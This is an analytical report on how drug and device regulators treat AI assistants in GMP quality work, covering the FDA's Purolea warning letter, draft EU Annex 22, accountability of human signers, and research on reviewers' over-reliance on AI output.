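Taken literally, that condition is broader than the violation the FDA found. Section 211.22(c) covers procedures and specifications, whereas "any output" would include a reply to an operator asking where to find a form. At a plant where staff ask 50 questions a day, someone from quality would have to clear all 50 replies before anyone used them. The FDA wrote the condition for one firm that had shown it could not judge such output, so the agency probably does not expect the same of every manufacturer. But a firm that lets operators act on uncleared answers should be able to explain why that is safe, and it cannot cite the letter as support.

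Purolea had not validated its manufacturing process, and the FDA's letter made no finding about validating the AI agent. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reads more into the letter, connecting the missing validation to a principle that firms must validate AI tools. DLA Piper takes that principle from a January 2025 draft guidance on AI used to support regulatory decisions, which Pharmaceutical Technology points out is not guidance on GMP documents. There are better reasons than this letter to test an assistant before relying on it.

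The case also offers limited evidence about better-run firms. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had released products without microbiological testing, accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and failed to review batch records before release. The firm was apparently small, and it probably would have received a warning letter even if it had never used AI.

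The Purolea letter also doesn't show how bad the AI-written documents were. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called them "completely inaccurate", but the FDA published no examples. Her other point, that nobody at the firm seems to have known enough about GMP to recognise that the AI was wrong, has better support. A large manufacturer with a trained quality unit would be very unlikely to overlook process validation altogether. Its risk is that a reviewer misses a subtler omission, and the letter doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Warning letters are also informal and advisory, as The FDA Group notes, and the status of the issues in them can change as the firm and the agency correspond.

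### Other FDA letters that mention AI

NutraIngredients counted the Purolea letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. In two earlier ones, AI was part of the product. FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) concerned software marketed for screening, diagnosing and treating muscle, joint and neurological disorders. Exer Labs had relied on an exemption for equipment that measures exercise, and the FDA said that diagnosis fell outside it. FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) made the same objection to an app that included a five-minute gaze test for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Both companies also lacked basic quality procedures, including one for corrective and preventive action, but the FDA did not attribute these gaps to AI.

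The law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* also distinguishes earlier letters, which dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, from the Purolea letter, the first about a company using AI as a compliance tool. Counts of "AI warning letters" that combine the two are therefore a poor measure of how often inspectors object to AI-drafted procedures.

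*The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), a keyword search by the software vendor Global Key Solutions, also suggests that such objections are rare. It reviewed five pieces of FDA correspondence that referred to AI. In each, the reference was one of eight or nine observations, alongside more serious, better-established violations. The search used the phrase "Artificial Intelligence", so it could have missed documents that named a chatbot or referred only to software.

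The Purolea letter still seemed to be the only one of its kind several months later, when Exponent (2026), a consultancy, called it "first-of-its-kind" on 1 September. The FDA publishes new letters regularly, so a similar one may have followed. An inspector may also criticise an unreviewed procedure without knowing that an assistant wrote it, because section 211.22(c) applies whoever the writer was.

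### What a signature attests

Section 211.22 does not explicitly say that the approver must be human. According to eCFR, Part 211 uses the definitions in section 210.3, which describe the quality control unit as any "person or organizational element" that the firm designates for quality duties. A firm might conceivably argue that an automated approval system is an organisational element, but the FDA ruled out that argument for Purolea when it asked for an authorised human representative.

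There are also practical reasons to require a human approver. Someone with authority to approve a procedure must also be able to reject it, explain the objection and resist a production manager who wants to start the batch. If the approval turns out to be wrong, an inspector can ask what the approver checked, and the firm can retrain that person or withdraw their authority. A firm can switch off or replace an assistant, but cannot hold it to account. If someone asks a language model why it approved a document last month, it will generate a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the original answer.

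A person with authority who signs a document attests that they examined it and judged it fit for use, not that they wrote it. Separate rules govern how an electronic signature is tied to a record. Because the signer need not be the author, a person can in principle approve text that no person wrote. It is harder to say whether they can properly answer for text they could not have written.

Qualified Persons already certify batches that depend on the work of microbiologists, engineers and auditors, whose jobs they could not all do themselves. Under Annex 16, they are expected to have detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility, which does not require being able to carry out each one. Checking a draft can also take less skill than writing it. A reviewer who could not develop a dissolution test may still be able to confirm that the limit in a draft matches the registered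 specification.

A Qualified Person who relies on a microbiologist's report is relying on someone who understands microbiology and can answer questions. There may be no such person behind an assistant's draft. Suppose the assistant revises the tablet press's changeover procedure and tells the operator to compare the settings code on the screen with the batch sheet before starting. A production engineer might know that this press shows the code only after it starts, but a quality reviewer who has never run the press could read the instruction several times and see nothing wrong.

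Production's approval under section 211.100 therefore becomes more important when an assistant does the drafting. An article in Pharmaceutical Technology by a quality lead at the drug company Takeda and the chief executive of the vendor GxPilot proposes a sensible order of work. Staff first collect the approved source documents. A subject expert then checks the draft against those sources and the process the site actually uses, and the quality unit approves it last. The vendor has a commercial interest in firms using such tools, but this order adds work for those firms.

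The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* suggests a useful test of whether the quality unit understands what it signs. The unit's representative should be able to explain why a particular requirement is in a procedure and confirm that someone checked it against the regulation. A quality unit that can only say the requirement came from the template fails, even if no AI was involved.

The test works less well for omissions. A signer at Purolea might have learned to explain every sentence in the AI-written procedures and still not have known that process validation was missing. A sole approver should know what the document ought to contain, even if they would have struggled to write it.

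### Why a vendor contract does not move the duty

A firm that buys an assistant remains responsible under the regulations for the assistant's errors, even if its contract requires the vendor to pay for some of the losses. If a wrong specification from the assistant leads the firm to release substandard tablets, the firm may be able to recover money from the vendor, but it still has to recall the tablets and answer to the FDA.

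The FDA told Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and that a drug's owner is responsible for its quality regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. That statement concerns companies that make, test or package drugs and does not mention software vendors. But the reasoning readily applies to them too, because a firm that remains responsible when another licensed manufacturer makes its tablets is surely no less responsible when it subscribes to a drafting tool.

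Device rules cover purchased services more directly. Exer Labs had no procedures for controlling its suppliers, and the FDA told it to consider suppliers of services as well as products. The FDA was applying the old version of part 820, but ISO 13485 also requires controls on purchased services and leaves the manufacturer responsible for processes it outsources. A device maker that uses an outside assistant for quality work should therefore assess the vendor as it would any other supplier whose service affects quality.

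Contracts still matter, because the firm needs information that only the vendor has. DLA Piper recommends terms on data integrity, validation and change management. Change management is easy to overlook, but if a vendor replaces the underlying model without notice, the firm's reviewers may unknowingly be checking drafts from a system that behaves differently.

The same problem arises when a drug company hires another firm to make its product. The contract manufacturer may use an assistant to write deviation reports that the drug company's quality unit then reads. Hubmayr argues that quality agreements between such companies are now incomplete if they don't cover AI, and suggests asking where the contractor uses it, what sources the AI draws on and how the records show human review. No regulator has adopted this view, but a company cannot judge how far to trust a report without knowing how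 the contractor produced and checked it.

### The objection that the signer is a scapegoat

Putting responsibility on the signer can look unfair. Management chooses the assistant, a vendor changes it, and an IT department decides which documents it searches. A quality reviewer has no say in these decisions, but the reviewer's name is on the document when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

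The worry is more serious for a Qualified Person in the EU, whose professional standing is at stake. Article 52 of the EU medicines directive allows member states to suspend a Qualified Person once administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin against them for failing to fulfil their obligations. A Qualified Person who relied on a misleading summary to certify a batch could face such proceedings, but the assistant's designers would not.

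Purolea is a poor example of this problem. The FDA addressed its letter to the owner and president, who could decide whether to use the AI, hire trained staff or stop production. Quality Magazine also blames the failure on a complete absence of governance at the company. The objection is stronger at a large manufacturer, where different people make those decisions.

US law can hold senior managers responsible as well as the most junior person who signed. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of the president of a national food-store chain over rodent contamination in a warehouse. Park argued that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. But the FDA had already told him about similar conditions at another of the company's warehouses, so he had reason to know the arrangement was not working. The court also accepted that an executive who was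 powerless to prevent a violation could raise that as a defence. By the same reasoning, a senior manager who keeps an assistant in use after repeated reports of serious errors would have trouble blaming the reviewers who missed some of them.

Another reply is that the signer can refuse. Section 211.22 gives the quality unit authority to reject a procedure, and a reviewer who cannot verify a draft can send it back. This reply works only if the reviewer has enough time to judge whether to refuse. Suppose a firm adopts an assistant and then expects each reviewer to approve 40 documents in an eight-hour day, which allows 12 minutes for each. Reading a 3,750-word procedure once at 240 words a minute takes about 16 minutes, not counting time to check sources. Under those conditions, the reviewer's authority to reject is mostly nominal, and the objection is right.

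Removing the signature would not help the reviewer or the patient, because nobody would then have the job of stopping a bad document. Firms can instead divide responsibility according to what each person controls. A named manager could answer for the assistant's performance and document store, a subject expert for the technical content of a draft, and the quality unit for the decision to approve it. Annex 16 already uses a similar arrangement when several Qualified Persons share responsibility for one batch, and requires them to record the division in a formally agreed document.

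Even a competent reviewer with enough time will sometimes approve a document that contains an error. The firm may still have broken the law, because US law can treat a drug as adulterated even if no one was careless. The error is a reason to correct the document and investigate how it got through, but it does not by itself show that the reviewer did the job badly. Firms that treat every missed error as a personal failing give reviewers a reason not to report errors they find after signing.

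## Which uses regulators allow, and how much review each needs

A quality unit may have full authority to approve a document but not be allowed to use a language model to prepare it. The main EU proposal on this, the draft artificial intelligence annex to the GMP guide (Annex 22), would exclude language models from the uses that matter most to patients. The European Commission and PIC/S, the inspectorates' cooperation scheme, consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The FDA's guidance on software for device makers instead starts from the consequences of software failure.

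### What draft Annex 22 covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* would add to Annex 11, the existing EU rules on computerised systems. It concerns AI models in critical applications, meaning those with "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". Data integrity means that records are complete, accurate and protected from improper changes. In critical applications, firms should use only models that are static and deterministic.

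A static model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. A dynamic model keeps learning during use, so it may later differ from the version the firm tested. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, while a probabilistic model may give different outputs. A camera system trained on photographs to spot chipped tablets would normally be both static and deterministic if its makers froze its parameters after training.

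Language models are usually static between the vendor's updates, but their output is usually probabilistic. At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the only candidates for the next piece of text are "60", with a score of 2, and "70", with a score of 1. The model writes "60" about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99 percent of the time at 0.2. At zero, the software always picks the candidate with the highest score.

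A firm might therefore set the temperature to zero and argue that its assistant is now deterministic. On a shared server, the output can still vary, because the server may process the same request alongside different ones each time. This can change the rounding in the arithmetic, and with it the word the model picks when two are nearly tied. The draft's wording is a bigger obstacle, because its exclusion names generative AI and large language models without any exception. The exclusion begins "Following the above", which suggests that it follows from the rule on deterministic output, so a firm could argue that a fully repeatable model falls outside its purpose. An inspector would still very probably apply the exclusion as written.

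The draft allows language models for non-critical uses if adequately qualified and trained staff are always responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use, an arrangement it calls a human-in-the-loop. Firms "may" consider the annex's other principles, such as those on testing, where they apply. This staff responsibility is therefore the only definite expectation the annex would add for much of what quality assistants now do.

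### Hard cases

PIC/S and the Commission did not define "direct impact", so firms would have to judge many uses for themselves. Suppose an operator asks the assistant for the turret speed limit, reads "72" and sets the press to 70, when the approved limit is 60. The impact is hard to call indirect, because the operator did not know the limit and the press will have made tablets before anyone else sees the answer. A firm could argue that the use is non-critical because the operator makes the decision and the approved instructions still apply. But the rule for non-critical uses expects the operator to ensure that the answer is suitable, and the operator can do that only by opening the approved instructions.

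A firm can mostly avoid the problem by having the assistant on the production line find and display the approved page instead of writing its own answer. The search may still return the wrong page, so the screen should show the document's product, version and status.

Grading a deviation looks more clearly critical. The draft's scope clause lists predicting and classifying data as examples of critical uses, and too low a grade can cut an investigation short. Two later clauses in the draft, which is about critical applications, cover models that contribute to a human decision, so the drafters evidently thought a use could be critical even when a person makes the decision. This weakens any argument that a model has no direct impact because a person approves every grade. On this reading, a language model used in non-critical work needs human review, but adding a reviewer does not make critical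 work non-critical.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk grade for each, which the quality team then approved. A periodic review compared the grades by site and found that deviations from one packaging site had always been graded medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile". Each grade had seemed plausible to the person who approved it. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and the tool may not have been a language model, but it is a good reason not to assume that approval makes automated grading safe.

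An assistant with retrieval is also hard to classify as static or dynamic. The draft's glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are all finally set, so adding a procedure to the document store would leave the assistant static. But the scope clause describes static models as ones that do not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data, and a new procedure is new data that changes the answers. The difference matters little while the annex excludes language models, but it would matter a great deal if the final version allowed only static ones in critical uses, because no plant can stop updating its procedures.

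A language model can also help make a tool that contains no language model. An engineer might ask the assistant to write a short program that stops the press from starting when the product code and the settings don't match. The finished program follows fixed rules, and the firm can review and validate it as ordinary software under Annex 11. The draft annex seems not to cover it, because that annex applies to models that acquired their function through training on data. An agent that writes a new database query for each question is different, because the language model still runs in the live system.

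### The dispute over the exclusion

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. A major theme, GMP Publishing reported, was that the annex should not ban particular technologies outright. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) argued this in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, which asked regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical uses where a firm can justify them based on risk. ISPE also wanted the annex to state that quality risk management applies to AI, and to refer to the existing guidance on that method without repeating its details.

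A risk-based rule would help most where a language model only adds a check. Suppose two people review a batch record by hand, and a language model then reads it and lists entries they may have missed. If the model misses something too, the firm is no worse off than without it, unless the reviewers read less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes. The draft would probably exclude this use because it can affect whether the batch is released. The firm would have to rely on the two reviewers alone, even if a trial had shown that the model regularly found errors they had missed.

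Regulators also have good reasons for caution. One is that probabilistic models are harder to test than deterministic ones. If a model answers a particular question wrongly one time in 20, a single test has a 95 percent chance of missing the fault. A tester would have to ask the same question 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once. With a deterministic model, one test shows how it will respond to that exact input. This advantage is smaller for a chatbot, because two operators will rarely word a question identically, and even a deterministic language model may change its answer when the wording changes.

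The European Medicines Agency (EMA) raised other concerns in its questions for an expert workshop, published in its *Good manufacturing practice*. It asked about uses where faults are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. It also asked how far guardrails, meaning software controls placed around a model, can reliably prevent or catch invented data and wrong recommendations. A guardrail may stop working when the vendor updates the model, and it may run on a supplier's servers, where the manufacturer cannot easily inspect it. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

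Another problem with a risk-based rule is that the firm that wants to use the tool also rates its risk. The firm may rate a use as low-risk before it knows the relevant facts, as could happen with the grade in the tablet-press case. An inspector can quickly find out whether a firm uses a language model in a critical application, but would need much longer to show that a 30-page risk assessment reached the wrong conclusion.

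EMA had been working on models in manufacturing well before the consultation. According to IFPMA, the agency's Quality Innovation Group held a workshop on digital manufacturing in 2023 and published preliminary considerations on process models in March 2024. By 2026 EMA was reconsidering the exclusion. In May, Brendan Cuddy of EMA told Bioprocess Online (2026) that the feedback clearly favoured an approach based on risk and use over one based purely on technology. Cuddy was describing the comments and did not commit the drafting group to following them.

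The workshop opened on 30 June 2026. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), industry speakers were to lead all six topics, three from the European drug-industry federation EFPIA, two from the Parenteral Drug Association and one from ISPE. Validation had the longest presentation, at 75 minutes, while human oversight had 35. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but because industry speakers led every topic, the open day probably reflected what manufacturers wanted more than what independent researchers thought. The drafting group was to review the contributions in a closed session the next day, and EMA expected the workshop to produce a report.

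### Whether the other clauses would exclude language models anyway

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that the dispute over the exclusion makes little practical difference because language models would still struggle to meet the draft's requirements on independent test data, explanations and confidence scores. Drapeau's objections are that nobody outside the vendor knows what text a model learned from, that models produce their explanations after the fact, and that their probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

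The objection about test data is the weakest of these. The draft lets a firm keep test data independent by collecting it after training has finished. A plant could write questions about its own new procedures, which the vendor's model cannot have seen. It would need to keep those questions from the vendor and write new ones for each new model, which is extra work but possible.

Explanations are a harder problem. For critical uses, the draft expects the system to record which features of the test data contributed to a decision. For a model that rejects chipped tablets, a heat map can show whether it responded to the chip or to a shadow. A language model's stated reason for grading a deviation as minor is not comparable evidence, because it is more generated text. Citations show which passages the model received but not how much each one influenced the answer. The draft asks for particular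 techniques only "where applicable", so a firm would have some room to propose another method.

Drapeau's point about confidence is right for long answers, but less so for a single grade. A firm could have the model grade several hundred past deviations whose grades experts had verified, and record the probability the model gave each proposed grade. If about 90 percent of the proposals with a probability near 0.9 were correct, the firm could use the probability to send doubtful cases to a person. A three-page investigation report has no comparable number, because it contains many claims and may leave something out. If regulators drop the exclusion but keep these clauses, language models would probably qualify more easily for narrow classification tasks than for writing assessments, even though classification is one of the draft's examples of a critical use.

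### Where the draft stands

The latest official estimate for the publication of Annex 22 is early 2027, and its final wording on language models may differ from the draft. In February 2026, EMA expected to finish the annex by the end of the year, but by June the EMA (2026) minutes of a meeting on medicines data gave early 2027 as the publication date. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November.

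Until then, Annex 22 is not in force, so a firm can use a language model in a critical application without breaching it. Annex 11 is already in force and requires firms to validate their computerised systems and manage the risks from them. It also requires that replacing a manual operation with a computer does not reduce product quality or quality assurance. A company that wants an assistant to grade deviations in the EU would take a considerable risk by building its whole deviation process around that function now. Making the function easy to switch off would be safer.

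### FDA software guidance and the joint principles

The February 2026 version of the FDA's guidance on computer software assurance applies to software that device makers use in production or in their quality systems. It does not cover medicines, but it is a worked-out example of the kind of rule ISPE wants. The manufacturer identifies the purpose of each software function, decides how much harm its failure could cause, and chooses tests to match that risk. A function has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

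One assistant can therefore need different levels of testing for different functions. Suppose a maker of infusion pumps uses an assistant to find procedures, route complaints and decide whether pumps with a faulty seal are acceptable. The first two functions would probably not be high-risk, because a failure would mostly cause delay. The seal decision would be high-risk, especially if nobody reviewed it. The FDA's examples of high process risk include software that judges, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. Adding a reviewer can thus lower the risk rating under the FDA's approach, but under draft Annex 22 it probably does not make a language model acceptable for a critical use.

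The FDA and EMA also jointly published ten principles in January 2026 on good practice for AI that produces or analyses evidence about medicines, including in manufacturing. The principles call for validation and oversight in proportion to risk in a defined context of use. Supporters of a risk-based Annex 22 can fairly point out that EMA has endorsed that approach elsewhere. But the principles are too general to settle whether a language model may grade a deviation, and regulators could accept all ten and still decide that some uses are too risky.

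Companies that sell in both markets have an interest in common rules. An industry representative strongly supported early convergence between regulators at a June 2026 meeting with the EMA, and suggested starting with principles, terminology, risk assessment and validation, according to the agency's notes. Until regulators agree, a company with plants in Ireland and Ohio may be allowed to use the same assistant to propose deviation grades at one plant but not at the other.

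### Whether a quality assistant is high-risk under the EU AI Act

An ordinary quality assistant is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can become high-risk if it is a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws include the rules for medical devices but not those for medicines. An AI function that controls the dose from an infusion pump could therefore be high-risk. An assistant that drafts cleaning procedures at the pump factory would not be, because it is not part of the pump.

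A system can also be high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The list includes monitoring and evaluating workers, but not answering questions about GMP or drafting deviation reports. An assistant could well be high-risk if a plant uses it to rank operators by how often they made mistakes in two years of deviations, so that managers can decide whom to retrain or dismiss. Plants that already blame most deviations on human error may start doing this without noticing, because the data and software are the same as for an ordinary trend analysis.

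The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules applied from 2 August 2026, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that the Commission issued guidelines on these duties, with examples of exceptions. A clearly labelled assistant on a company's internal network should meet these duties easily.

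The Act's categories are a poor guide to how much review an answer needs in a medicines plant. A language model that released batches by itself would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but it would clearly breach both the draft annex and the existing rules on batch certification.

### An illustrative grading of ten tasks

None of these documents lists tasks with the review each one needs, but a firm can draw up its own list by asking how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether a later independent check would catch it. EMA's concern about serious faults that are hard to detect covers both questions. A check is independent here only if it starts from something other than the assistant's output, such as the press log, the original reports or a test of the tablets.

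The table applies the two questions to ten tasks as an illustration, not a rule. Another plant could reasonably grade several of the tasks differently.

| Task | Harm from a wrong answer | Would a later independent check catch it? | Review before anyone relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the current cleaning procedure | Low, if the user works from the document itself | Usually: the document system shows the version in force | The user opens the procedure and confirms the product and version |
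| Correct the English in a finished report | Low to moderate: a changed word can change a fact | Usually: the approver has the original records | The author compares the two versions |
| Draft a deviation report from notes and the press log | Moderate | Often: the log is still there to compare | The investigator checks each fact against the log |
| Sort the year's deviations by type of cause | Moderate: a wrong category can hide a trend | Sometimes: other trend data may show the problem | A reviewer sorts a random sample again from the original reports |
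| Revise a changeover procedure | High: the error recurs at every changeover | Often, if the plant tries the procedure on the press first | A production expert and the quality unit each check it |
| Summarise earlier deviations for an investigation | High: a missing case can lead to the wrong cause | Rarely: later readers see only the summary | The investigator runs a separate search |
| Propose a grade for a deviation | High | Rarely: a low grade shortens the investigation that might expose it | A qualified person grades it from the evidence before seeing the proposal |
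| Tell an operator the speed limit during a run | High | Rarely before the press has made tablets | The assistant displays the approved page and writes no answer |
| Judge whether a deviation affected the tablets | Very high | Rarely: the batch decision relies on this judgment | An expert reaches the conclusion from the data; the assistant only gathers documents |
| Release the batch | Very high | No: the tablets go to patients | The quality unit or Qualified Person decides; the assistant takes no part |

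The share of errors that later checks catch can matter as much as how often the assistant is wrong. If an assistant performs a task N times, is wrong in a fraction e of them, and later checks catch a fraction c of the errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors get through. Suppose it finds 400 procedures and grades 400 deviations in a year, and is wrong 5 percent of the time at both, making 20 errors in each task. If users notice 90 percent of the wrong procedures but later checks catch only 10 percent of the wrong grades, two wrong procedures and 18 wrong grades get through. These rates are invented, and few plants will know their own c, but a rough estimate is better than assuming that every signature counts as a check.

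People can easily mistake the number of signatures for the amount of independent review. If three people approve a conclusion based on the same summary, but none of them checks that summary against the original deviations, it has had no independent check.

The grading roughly matches the draft annex at both ends of the table. Finding a procedure and correcting English are almost certainly non-critical, and the last four tasks are probably critical, so the draft would exclude language models from them. The tasks in between are harder to classify. For example, a revised procedure affects every later batch, but only after two approvals, and a firm could argue either way about whether that impact is direct.

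A task's grade can also change without any change to the assistant. Finding a procedure is low-risk for someone at a desk with time to read it, but much riskier for an operator who has stopped a press and will act on the first line of the result. If a plant saves time by no longer trying out revised procedures on the press, it loses the check most likely to catch an instruction that operators cannot follow. The two people who approve the procedure would then have to find that error by reading.

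## How reviewers come to over-rely on the assistant

Two reviewers can miss the same error in a procedure, and this is more likely when the assistant that wrote it is usually right. Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output without the checking that its error rate calls for. Rejecting correct output is called under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats reliance as appropriate only when people avoid both.

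Suppose a quality reviewer reviews 50 deviation summaries in an eight-hour day. That allows 9.6 minutes for each, with no breaks or phone calls. Two of the 50 are wrong. One grades a deviation too low, and the other leaves out a fact that points to a different cause. The reviewer is competent and means to do the job properly, but could still sign both for several reasons.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over one's own evidence or judgment. People with this bias make errors of commission, such as signing "minor" when their own evidence points to "major". They also make errors of omission, failing to act on a problem because the system did not mention it.

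Researchers first described the bias in aviation, long before language models. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review focused on clinical decision-support software. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they documented how often the bias occurs and what strengthens or weakens it.

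*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment from this period, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

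Because of automation bias, the reviewer with 50 summaries can be expected to misgrade some deviations that they could have graded correctly without the assistant. The reviewer may read an event description that suggests "major", see "minor" in the summary, and assume that the assistant took something else into account.

### Complacency under workload

Complacency is a failure to check an automated system often enough, usually because something else needs attention. Parasuraman and Manzey linked it to handling several tasks at once. A complacent reviewer may know that the assistant makes mistakes but still check too little because a production manager is on the phone and there are 30 summaries left to review.

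People also defer more when an answer is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A busy reviewer will therefore probably keep checking details that take seconds, such as the product code and the date, but stop checking the grade and the cause, which take longest because they require opening the press log or searching old deviations.

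Reviewers miss some checks because they lack time, not because they are complacent. A full check takes 20 minutes, so the reviewer could complete only 24 of the 50.

Time pressure does not fully explain over-reliance. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems designed to test whether they would question a tempting first answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that accuracy was about 46 percent without the chatbot, 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Changing time pressure in one later experiment and incentives in another affected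 overall performance, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy in every condition. The participants were solving puzzles, not doing their jobs, but the result suggests that a lighter workload alone would not eliminate over-reliance.

### Anchoring on a fluent draft

People who start from a suggested value tend to end up too close to it, even when they know it needs adjusting. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional reviewers did a task quite close to grading deviations. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with each of five answers already marked right or wrong, along with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told half the teachers that the proposed score came from a colleague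 and the other half that it came from an AI system.

Teachers could have worked out the fair score by counting the correct answers. When the fair score was 8, their scores were still off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had proposed a score of 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. In a regression, the estimated difference between the two labels was 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the fair score was 2, the label made no statistically significant difference. No group graded the work without a proposed score, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from teachers' ordinary disagreements about marks.

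The lenient case matters more in a medicines plant, because the dangerous error is a grade that is too low. Goulas and colleagues give no reason to think reviewers would correct such a grade less if it came from an assistant than from a colleague. But a firm whose reviewers already approve each other's grades without proper checking should expect them to do the same with the assistant's.

A deviation summary also gives reasons, and how the assistant presents them may affect how often reviewers accept a wrong summary. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as step-by-step reasoning or as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each. The step-by-step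 format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The other two formats had no statistically clear effect.

When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that same diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for the other formats. A summary that lists five possible causes of a deviation, most likely first, has a similar format. It seems thorough because it mentions alternatives, which may make reviewers more likely to accept the first cause. However, GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in the list format and four or five in the others, so the percentages come from different sets of cases. Some radiologists may also have reached the wrong diagnosis without GPT-4's influence.

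Omissions are hard to spot in any draft, as *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, also reports. Editing the draft may make them harder to spot. The reviewer might correct a date in the second faulty summary and tidy a sentence, feel more confident that the summary is sound after making those corrections, and sign it with the important fact still missing.

A polished draft can also give a reviewer an excuse to agree with a supervisor. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed a valuation containing planted errors. Those who thought their tools were more sophisticated leaned further towards the conclusion they believed their supervisors wanted. If a reviewer knows that production needs the batch by Friday, a well-written summary proposing a "minor" classification may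 have a similar effect.

How a company describes its assistant might also affect how much reviewers rely on it, though the evidence is weaker. In the working paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) presented AI as an employee to some of 1,261 human resources and finance managers. They detected no statistically significant effect on the number of errors found across the whole sample. Only managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts found fewer errors, by 16 percent. Those managers also asked for additional review more often, so each may have been counting on someone else to find the errors. The same limit applies to the 18 percent drop reported in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which is based on the working paper.

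### Lower vigilance when errors are rare

When the assistant is more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to find. If a reviewer checks 50 summaries a day and 4 percent are wrong, two will contain errors. At 0.2 percent, there is one bad summary every ten working days on average, and the reviewer may go weeks without a reason to think checking is worth the effort. Researchers in baggage screening and medical imaging have found a similar pattern, called the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

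This could cancel out some of the benefit of a better assistant. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 summaries a day, 4 percent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. On average, 0.4 errors get through each day. If an update cuts the error rate to 1 percent but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20 percent of the errors, 0.4 a day still get through, and the firm would see only that the assistant had improved. These detection rates are invented, and a fall that steep may be unlikely.

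In a November 2026 interview, *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (O'Connell), the consultant Brice Dreamer argues that a tool that is right 99 percent of the time can make the remaining 1 percent more troublesome, because users have become too trusting. Dreamer adds that a correction rate of zero could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. This is a consultant's opinion without data, but a manufacturer could not tell from the correction rate alone which of the two had happened.

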